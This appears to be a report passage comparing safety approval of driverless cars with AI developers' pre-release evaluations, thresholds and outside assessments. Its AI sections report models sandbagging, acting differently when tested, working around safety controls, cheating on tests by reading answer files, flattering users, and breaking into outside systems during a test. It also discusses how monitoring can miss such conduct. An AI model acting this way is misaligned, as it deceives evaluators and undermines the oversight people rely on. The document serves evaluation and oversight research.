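| Simulation | Thousands of variations, including crashes too dangerous to stage | Anything the designers left out of the simulator, such as dust |
| Track tests | Real sensors and brakes in a staged emergency | Situations nobody staged, and faults that take hours to appear |
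| Road tests | Unstaged traffic and local rules | Emergencies too rare to turn up during the test |
| Monitoring in use | Rare events and conditions nobody expected | Nothing in principle, but the public is already exposed |

The audit belongs on this list because it can reveal faults that a team already knows about. An auditor who asked Princeton's team for its list of open faults would have learned in an afternoon that Prospect Eleven's computer was slowing down, if the team answered honestly. The audit would not have revealed Golem 2's memory fault, which its team had not discovered.

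A maker can also check its simulator against what the same car did on a track, and an authority can check both against what happens in service. If the results disagree, at least one is wrong, which is useful to know before the maker relies on a million simulated miles.

### The UN regulation

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two regulations on automated driving in June 2026, according to FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). One is for countries that use type approval, in which an authority approves each vehicle design before sale. The other is a technical regulation under a separate treaty, whose members include countries such as the United States where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

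The first of these, numbered 185, will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object.

The drafters deliberately limited the role of track tests. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said the texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation. The maker must submit a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk, with its claims and supporting evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.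 Makers must also show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet set criteria for credibility (UN News, 2026).

A fixed test suits seat belts because the same forces act on every seat belt in a crash, but a robotaxi in a city centre and a lorry on a motorway face such different hazards that one list of scenarios would be too easy for one of them or irrelevant to the other. Authorities therefore have good reason to ask for a written safety argument instead, though they then have to judge a long document written by the applicant, who has the most to gain from a pass.

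The authority can still run its own tests, which the regulation calls confirmatory. A European Commission proposal for explaining this rule, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would let an assessor choose scenarios after reading the safety case. These scenarios could be inside the approved operating conditions, at their edge or outside them, and some could be virtual. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposal from SAE, the engineers' standards body, says the tests are meant to verify that the maker's own testing was accurate. It would also let the assessor request extra scenarios or variations, under protocols agreed with the maker.

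This makes the track test much like an auditor's check of a few invoices. Suppose a maker reports 1,000 scenarios and an assessor repeats 20 chosen at random. If 10 percent of the reported results are wrong, the assessor has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one wrong result, but if 1 percent are wrong, the chance is only 18 percent. An assessor who picks the scenarios that look weakest should have a better chance, so the freedom to choose matters more than the number of tests. Repeating any number of reported scenarios won't reveal a hazard that the maker never considered.

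Assessors will have to start without finished guidance on what evidence is good enough. That guidance may come up for adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), about two months after the regulation can take effect. Until then, two authorities could reasonably ask for quite different amounts of proof.

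### What the EU makes a car do

The European Union has had its own rules since 2022, and they give physical tests a larger role. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers vehicles that drive themselves within a set area, along a fixed route or while parking. The national authority that grants approval may accept simulations as part of the evidence, but it must also carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests suited to the vehicle's operating conditions. The table lists some of these tests.

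| Situation | Where | What the test includes at least |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping in lane | Track | Five minutes, with a swerving vehicle ahead and another close alongside |
| Following | Track | The vehicle ahead brakes at 6 m/s² or more until it stops |
| People crossing | Track | A pedestrian dummy at 5 km/h and a cyclist at 15 km/h |
| Revealed obstacle | Track | The vehicle ahead swerves away from something stationary in the lane |
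| Harmless object | Track | No braking harder than 5 m/s² for a manhole lid or a small branch |
| Junctions | Road | Three-way and four-way junctions and roundabouts, with and without other traffic |
| Traffic rules | Road | Speed limits, signals, crossings and roadworks |

The test with the harmless object checks whether a vehicle brakes or swerves when it has no need to. The NQE recorded such errors only by accident. Golem 2 swerved for reflective dots and Meteor for dust, but a vehicle that hesitated without cause and still passed every gate lost only time. In traffic, a car that brakes hard for a manhole lid may get hit from behind.

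The scenarios are public, so a maker can prepare for them. To make that preparation less useful, the authority chooses the details, such as the car's speed, the target's type and distance from the middle of the lane, and how sharply the road bends. Five speeds, three targets, three positions and four curves make 180 versions of one scenario. NaviGATOR's team could move its planned path 12 inches away from a particular wall between runs, but such a change helps little if the maker does not know where the wall will be. The authority can also add its own scenarios, and the maker must show that the car stays under control in untested conditions.

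Assessors also test how the car responds to faults, by feeding false signals into individual parts of the system to imitate a failure. If the car can no longer drive, it should stop in the safest possible place. The NQE inspection had no such test, and Golem 2 needed one. Today's test might not have caught Alice's combination of faults, because the official form for the results refers to a "single failure".

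The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a human-driven vehicle in comparable service. But the maker chooses the criteria for showing that its car meets this standard, using accident data where they exist, and the authority judges whether the argument is sound. Track tests cannot settle whether the car meets the standard, because a car that brakes for a dummy in all twenty trials might still fail one time in ten, by the same arithmetic that applied to Stanley's four runs.

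EU approval also depends on how the manufacturer manages safety. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its safety management, valid for at most three years, and must report serious crashes without delay. It must also show in a yearly report that its cars perform on the road as they did in the assessment before sale. The cars must record which software was running at each crash or failure, which should make it easier to separate one version's record from another's.

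### A cap on numbers, and parking first

For most uses, the EU also lets a maker register no more than 1,500 cars of one type across the Union each year under the exemptions that driverless vehicles have needed since 2022. This improves safety by limiting how many cars a hidden fault can affect. A fleet of that size can still gather a lot of driving data. If 1,500 cars drove day and night at 25 mph, they would cover RAND's 275 million miles in about ten months.

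The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift the limit in March 2026, starting with cars that park themselves. Self-parking is the easiest case to test on a closed site because the car drives at no more than 30 km/h in a place that a test facility can copy fairly exactly. The tests put an obstacle in places such as behind a bend, at both ends of a ramp and in the middle of a parking space. The car has to avoid every collision with anything on its path or crossing it, whereas the general rules allow for unavoidable collisions.

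The definition of "smallest relevant object", the obstacle in several of these parking tests, looks weak. It is the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the maker specifies it, so a maker that specified a larger object would face an easier test. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and can demand further scenarios, so a competent one should insist on an object the size of a toddler, but the rules would be better if they gave a size.

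The EU usually incorporates UN vehicle rules, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU law (European Commission, 2025). If Regulation 185 becomes an alternative, manufacturers may be able to choose between a route with a published minimum of tests and one that leaves more to the assessor.

### California and the federal government

California has no official driving test for driverless cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public use. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission.

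Under the rules that California adopted in 2018, companies did their own closed-course testing. A company applying to test vehicles without a driver had to certify that it had already tested them in controlled conditions, as close as practicable to those in which they would operate. The DMV did not have to observe these tests. Companies also had to report crashes, and those testing vehicles had to report how often a person or the system itself ended autonomous driving.

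Such a system relies heavily on companies being honest. In October 2023 the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. One ground was that the company had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology. A track test would not have prevented the crash, in which a human driver's car first threw the pedestrian into the Cruise car's path. But an authority that depends on companies for its evidence needs ways to check it, such as confirmatory tests.

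The federal government requires less before a car goes on the road. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet national safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights but not whether software can drive. Once vehicles are on the road, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and press for recalls. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles.

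The UN's second text could bring the United States closer to the other systems. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a draft that requires audited safety management and evidence from tracks, roads and simulation, but sets no explicit performance figures. A country that votes for such a text agrees to begin considering it for national law, but does not have to adopt it.

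The American approach has produced the best evidence so far, because it let Waymo drive enough miles for a useful count of injuries. This is a strong argument for the approach, but it relies partly on the good outcome. A less careful company could have obtained its first permits with much the same paperwork.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic signals across much of the city went dark. Many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

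Waymo later said that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At some of them, though, a car sent a request for a remote worker to confirm what it had detected. The power cut produced so many requests at once that responses were delayed, and cars stayed stopped while they waited.

A single car tested on a track at one dark signal would probably have passed. It would have stopped, perhaps sent a question to support staff, received an answer within seconds and driven on. If cars request help at one dark signal in twenty, one car on a test track has an occasional short delay, but a fleet making 7,000 crossings sends 350 requests, many of them in the same few hours. The weakness was in the fleet and its support staff, which no test of a single vehicle measures.

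The EU rules nearly cover this problem. Their examples of critical situations include a lost connection and an absent remote operator, and a car that handled those well would not have waited long in a junction. But the minimum list of road tests includes only working signals and police officers directing traffic, not failed signals. Singapore's assessment of remote operations could cover an overload if the examiners think to simulate one.

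Both of California's regulators began looking into the stoppages. Waymo's remedy was to give its cars information about local power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer requests for help, and to revise its emergency procedures. This should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake or a mobile network failure could still trigger requests from hundreds of cars at once. Baidu's robotaxis have also frozen in Wuhan, prompting a flurry of calls to the police, according to The Edge Singapore.

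### Stopped school buses

American drivers must usually stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. Austin's school district counted 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing its buses between the start of the school year and late November.

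The Atlanta car had come out of a driveway that the bus partly blocked, and Waymo said the lights and the stop sign were not visible from that angle. A test with a bus straight ahead in the lane would have missed this problem. An examiner who varied the bus's position, as European authorities vary the position of a dummy, would have been more likely to find it, but only if the scenarios included a school bus. The EU's minimum list does not include one, which is understandable for European streets but shows why a vehicle approved in one country needs new tests in another.

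In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles, having already sent out an update by 17 November. But the Austin district reported further violations after that date, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry.

No child was hurt in these cases, so they did not affect Waymo's crash figures. The Austin school district found the violations by reviewing footage from cameras on its buses. NHTSA's crash reports would not have revealed them, because there was no crash. A regulator that relies on monitoring also has to collect reports of near misses and broken rules, preferably from someone other than the company. The EU's yearly reports do include events without a crash, but the manufacturer compiles them, and a car that fails to recognise a stopped school bus may not record that it broke the rules.

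## How AI developers decide that a model is safe to release

Before releasing an AI model, a developer tests it with an *evaluation battery*, a set of tests that help the developer decide whether to release the model, to whom and with what restrictions. In the United States and the European Union, the developer makes that decision without needing an authority's approval, whereas in Singapore an authority must first approve a driverless car.

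This section covers large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. They learn from huge amounts of text and can write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some safety tests measure dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others look for misconduct, such as deceiving users or getting round restrictions. Testers also attack the developer's safeguards, for example by wording a dangerous request so that the model answers it anyway.

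The developer compares the results with thresholds it has set in advance. If a model crosses one, the developer usually has to add safeguards but may still be able to release it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may release a model at the "High" level once the risks have been sufficiently reduced. A model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at that level, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for release rather than shelving the model.

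### Claude Mythos 5.1, from tests to release

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published the test results for a model it was releasing in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that block dangerous requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. The results are in a *system card*, the document developers publish alongside a new model. The table sets out the main stages described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

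| What Anthropic assessed | What it found | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons (threshold CB-1) | Could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background | Threshold met, so Fable keeps its biological safeguards |
| Help with novel weapons (threshold CB-2) | Could not replace rare experts | Threshold not met, "with some uncertainty" |
| Automating AI research | Well below Anthropic's own researchers | Risk low |
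| Running influence campaigns | Score in the range linked to a threshold | Inconclusive |
| Cyberattacks | Strongest of any model it had released | Safeguards with a wider margin |
| Misconduct | Slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 | Risk of catastrophic harm low, no longer "very low" |
| Resistance of Fable's safeguards to attack | No critical way round them found | General release of Fable |

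For the influence campaigns, Anthropic used simulated people to test a version of the model without safeguards. The model scored within the range Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive for two reasons. The test appeared saturated, meaning that models now score too near the top to be told apart, and a model that fools simulated people may not fool real ones.

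A low score on an easy test is good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, which supports releasing it. But a high score may show only that the test was easy, so it doesn't count against release. A developer that relies on such a test needs a harder one ready for when a model scores high.

Anthropic raised the rating for misconduct from "very low" to "low", mainly because of events outside the battery, namely recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. Its own audit compared Mythos 5.1 with earlier Claude models, which helps to spot a decline but doesn't show whether any of them is safe enough.

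### The biology decision in November

Ten weeks later, Anthropic announced the next version, again in two forms, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company had to decide once more whether the model had reached CB-2, and concluded that it had not. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's review of the new system card, quotes much of the evidence.

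In one exercise, participants had 16 hours to work on a demanding problem with the model's help. Of the 16 who worked on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Of the 16 who worked on rare earths, 14 said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, or 120 hours at eight hours a day. The estimate for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 working days.

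But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited literature that was only loosely relevant.

The time saved had nearly doubled while the quality of the plans stayed low, so Anthropic had to weigh one against the other, much as DARPA had to weigh TerraMax's gates against its time. Anthropic's conclusion seems right, since a plan that graders rate at 3 out of 10 is a poor substitute for a rare expert. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have crossed the threshold, and called such marginal verdicts "a function of vibes". If Anthropic had announced beforehand that, say, two reports above 5 out of 10 would count as crossing CB-2, outsiders could have checked the decision.

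### Why a low score can mislead

Every team at the NQE wanted its vehicle to score as high as possible, but in a test of dangerous ability, a low score is more convenient for the developer. A capable model may score low because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, or because its safety training makes it refuse the task. It could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*, or behave differently because it detects that it is being tested.

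Developers can deal with refusals by testing a version of the model without safeguards, as Anthropic did for influence campaigns. Sandbagging is harder to rule out. Anthropic's monitoring found no cases of it in Mythos 5.1, but that is weaker evidence because the company also found the model to be among the most capable it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection.

Even repeated failures don't prove that a model can't do something, though a single success proves that it can. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR could not set a limit. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on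 past trends, the mistakes it had observed and some extra information from Anthropic.

Tests for misconduct also have to catch rare events. Monitoring inside Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working round safety controls to finish a user's task in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses checked. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. By the rule of three, testers would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A model in public use can produce that many responses very quickly.

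### How the release decision compares with the NQE

| | The NQE in 2005 | AI release decisions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the tests look for | Abilities the organiser wanted | Largely abilities and behaviour nobody wants |
| Standard | Ranking for a limited number of places | Thresholds, many of them in words |
| Weighing of results | Undisclosed | No general formula, but written reasons |
| Examiner | DARPA | Mostly the developer, with some outsiders |
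| Retesting after changes | Further runs after repairs | New tests for each major version |
| Means of stopping the system | E-stop and a crew in a truck | Blocking programs, monitoring, halt orders and withdrawal |
| What a pass allowed | One race on a closed route | Use by the public or by vetted customers |

DARPA was a more independent examiner than an AI company that tests its own model. It had no vehicle in the race, while a company that delays a model can lose sales and fall behind its rivals. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. A board committee oversees those leaders.

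AI developers explain their decisions better than DARPA did. Anthropic gave its reasons for considering the manipulation result inconclusive, so readers can dispute them, whereas DARPA never explained why it chose Meteor over Tommy.

A threshold also avoids the quota that made the NQE a poor test of safety, because in principle every model could fail. Outsiders do rank the companies, though. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded developers' safety practices, placing Anthropic first and failing xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Coming first doesn't show that Anthropic's models are safe, just as the vehicle that went farthest in the 2004 race still covered only seven miles.

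The developers also write the thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI began rewriting its own framework the same month, after Astra had come close to the Critical level. Some revision makes sense because companies learn more about the risks over time. But if a company changes a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders need to compare the old and new versions to judge whether the company was fixing a flawed threshold or relaxing a sound one.

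Experts can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz objected more strongly to the corresponding decision on Mythos 5.2. METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3.

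### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had the opposite problem when it was about to update GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update's test scores looked good, but some testers were uneasy. In May, the company described what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, so no score reflected what the testers had noticed. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the model was validating users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

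OpenAI thought the model had learned to please users partly because of a new training signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people often approve of an answer that agrees with them. The user trial had a similar weakness because it measured whether people liked the model, so it could not have been a good check for this problem.

OpenAI concluded that it had made the wrong decision, and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics were good. That is sensible, but testers may also have felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI could find out how much weight testers' concerns deserve by recording them before every release and comparing them with what happened afterwards.

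OpenAI could withdraw the update quickly because the model ran on its own computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't recall the copies that others have downloaded.

### Safety cases and METR's review

AI developers are starting to write safety cases, which the new UN rules will also require from makers of driverless cars. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any advanced training run with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it is hard to match the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

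Anthropic's *Risk Report* contains something close to a safety case about misconduct by its models. It makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment (a broad tendency to pursue harmful aims) is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm in several other cases. Because the claims are separate, a critic can identify a weak one and check whether the conclusion holds without it.

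Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Like Anthropic, they concluded as their best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

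An argument that depends on a model's limits gets weaker as models become more capable. The review covered the models of July 2026, and Anthropic had released two stronger versions by mid-November. The first limitation the company lists is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, which would undermine the part of the argument METR found most convincing.

The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part. It did neither, and the changes it suggested did not alter the conclusions.

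### Reviews before release, and the halt order

A model can do damage before it is released. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got into outside computer systems during an internal cybersecurity test. The company then paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). A single test just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in. DARPA faced the same problem on a smaller scale, so it inspected every vehicle's E-stop before allowing a scored run.

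OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into three stages, with a review between stages. During research, the model runs in a closed environment with no live internet access. The company then tests the model's alignment and lets staff use it under close monitoring. The model goes to outside users only after that, with further protections against misuse.

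During research, OpenAI's central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If the model can't interfere with that system, this design is better than the pause command on Golem 2, which depended on the computer that had crashed. But in 35 seconds a truck moving at 30 mph would cover about 470 metres, and a model can send a great many commands. OpenAI therefore also needs the closed environment to contain the model until the halt takes effect.

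Safeguards also have to keep working after someone has checked them, because a one-off test before release can't catch a gap that opens later. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent blog post, reports that Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. The gap led the company to raise its estimate of the past risk from known chemical and biological weapons, which stayed within "low".

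### Outside assessors

Developers have used outside testers for years, but often on restrictive terms. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it a version without guardrails and access to the model's unedited reasoning. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the results (METR, 2026).

Testing a finished model from outside also reveals little about how its developer uses and monitors it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argued that periodically assessing a whole company was a much more promising way to judge misalignment risk than assessing one model at its release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommended that assessors work continuously inside companies and publish detailed reports at least every three months.

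In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

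OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the pilot fell short of the promise. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI had earlier asked for time to fix problems before assessors published them. A short delay is normal for security flaws, which criminals could otherwise exploit, but it would be harder to justify if the company released the model in the meantime.

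Apollo negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. A report of no problems means little if readers don't know what the assessors were allowed to examine.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by simulated attacks. Developers must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Under a more detailed voluntary code of practice, a company defines its own risk levels, decides which risks are acceptable and gives the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model around the time of its release.

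Both companies have written compliance documents for these rules and for a Californian transparency law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models in public use. In some cases it also covers models that only staff use, where the concern is that a model might evade human oversight.

The Act does not set a score that a model must reach or stay below. Before approving a driverless car, by contrast, EU authorities must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests. For AI models, the Commission mostly intervenes after release. Since August 2026 it has had the power to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

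### Flexible judgement or binding thresholds

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as a science in which the company learns from gradual release as well as from theory. Developers have good reason to leave room for judgement. Tests go out of date quickly, as Anthropic's manipulation test did, and a fixed limit on a saturated test could hold back a harmless model. Developers may also train a model towards a published pass mark, as CARLA entrants learned when to stop driving. At OpenAI in 2025, the scores, read strictly, supported releasing the flattering update, but human judgement was against it.

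Critics such as Mowshowitz point out that the numbers go up with each model and the developer decides afterwards whether they are high enough. A company under commercial pressure can find a plausible reason to accept each small step, even if everyone involved is honest. A binding threshold would force it to say in advance what result would change its decision. OpenAI partly agrees, since it has called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules based on models' capabilities.

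A rule could combine the two positions by leaving experts free to judge the evidence but fixing what happens when they can't decide, for example by treating a threshold as crossed until a better test shows otherwise. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to apply whatever safeguards it requires at Tier 2 to Mythos 5.1 until it had a harder manipulation test. Some of the restrictions would be unnecessary. Anthropic already accepts this in cybersecurity, where Fable 5.1's safeguards block some harmless requests to keep a wider safety margin.

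## Where AI test results fail to carry over to real use

Good results at the NQE often did not carry over to the desert because the scores left things out, the teams knew the course and the runs were short. AI tests have the same weaknesses, several of which researchers have measured. Unlike the 2005 vehicles, AI models can also recognise that they are being tested.

### Code that passes its tests but needs more work

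Developers often measure a model's programming ability with automatic tests. The model changes the code of an open-source project to fix a real problem, and the change counts as a success if the program then passes a set of checks. SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely cited tests of this kind, has 500 problems from 12 projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Like the gate count at the NQE, the checks measure one kind of success and leave out most other qualities.

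METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with a reviewer's judgement. Researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, 18 problems from two large software projects. The projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, had needed 1.3 hours per problem on average. The model's changes passed the maintainers' tests 38 percent of the time. The researchers reviewed 15 changes by hand and found that none was ready to use.

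Four of those 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and one had an error in its main function. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed, about a third of the time the maintainers had needed for the whole job. The model had therefore done useful work, but the test score overstated how much of the job was finished. Four changes are a tiny sample, and the formula applied earlier to Stanley's four runs shows only that at least 47 percent of the changes that pass need more work.

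In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI. Their acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic score, according to daily.dev's page of the same title.

Maintainers also reject some human work, so the researchers had them review 47 changes written by people. The maintainers accepted 68 percent. After adjusting for this, the researchers concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that pass the tests. The adjustment is uncertain because, with only 47 changes, the true acceptance rate for human work could be anywhere from about 54 to 80 percent.

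METR also pointed out that the models had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and that better instructions might fix many of the problems. Models have improved a lot since these studies, so the measured gap is probably out of date. Automatic tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that project members often write a test to check one particular change, so a different solution can fail it even when that solution is correct.

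### Tests whose answers are public

NQE teams could study the course between runs. An AI model can also learn a test, even if no one intends it, because its training text may include the problems and their solutions. Researchers call this *contamination*. According to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026), OpenAI argued in February 2026 that contamination and badly designed tests had made SWE-bench Verified a poor measure of progress among the best models.

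One way to measure contamination is to test models on new problems of the same kind and difficulty. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for a public set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though many of the strongest showed little or no drop. Familiarity with the public problems had raised some scores, but the best models could do the arithmetic.

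An agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can also look up the answer during the test. METR had to exclude several runs in which Claude found the human solution online. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found both leaked solutions and agents that exploited weaknesses in the grading in its own tests.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how much cheating can inflate a score. He ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but only 26.1 percent of the time without cheating. They cheated by searching for published solutions or reading the answer from the test's own files.

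Telling the models not to cheat helped only partly. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions increased cheating in four models. Earlier audits of one cybersecurity test set found much less cheating. One found it in 0.3 percent of all logs, and another in 3.4 percent of successful runs.

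In a test of dangerous ability, this kind of cheating usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is, because an attacker's real target has no published solution. In a test of good behaviour, familiarity with the test can make a model look safer than it is, because a model that has learned to refuse a well-known list of dangerous requests may still answer one that is not on the list.

### Rare failures among millions of uses

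As the previous section explained, testers need about 30,000 runs to have a good chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues proposed a way to forecast rarer failures from fewer tests. For each test query, they estimate the probability *p* that the model would give the dangerous response, without waiting for it to occur and even if *p* is tiny. They then study how the highest *p* grows as they add queries.

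They convert each probability into a score:

score = −ln(−ln *p*)

Under the statistical theory of extreme values, the highest score among *n* queries should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of *n*:

highest score ≈ *a* + *b* × ln(*n*)

Researchers estimate *a* and *b* from a small test and extend the line. If the riskiest of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of producing the dangerous response, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance, then each tenfold increase in queries reduces −ln *p* by a third. The riskiest of a million queries would have about a 6.5 percent chance, even though a test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have produced no failures.

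Jones, Tong and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict when several kinds of undesirable behaviour would appear, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. But the method assumes that the later queries are of the same kind as the test queries. Golem 2's memory failure depended on driving over new ground, so its team could not have predicted it from any number of laps at the speedway.

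Rare failures can also come in clusters, which makes an average rate misleading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which the company's models had broken into outside computer systems. The search found four, or about one in 120 million. All four occurred in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner, in which a configuration error had left the model connected to the internet. The risk was therefore far higher than average in those tests, and probably far lower in most of the other transcripts.

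### Long tasks and groups of agents

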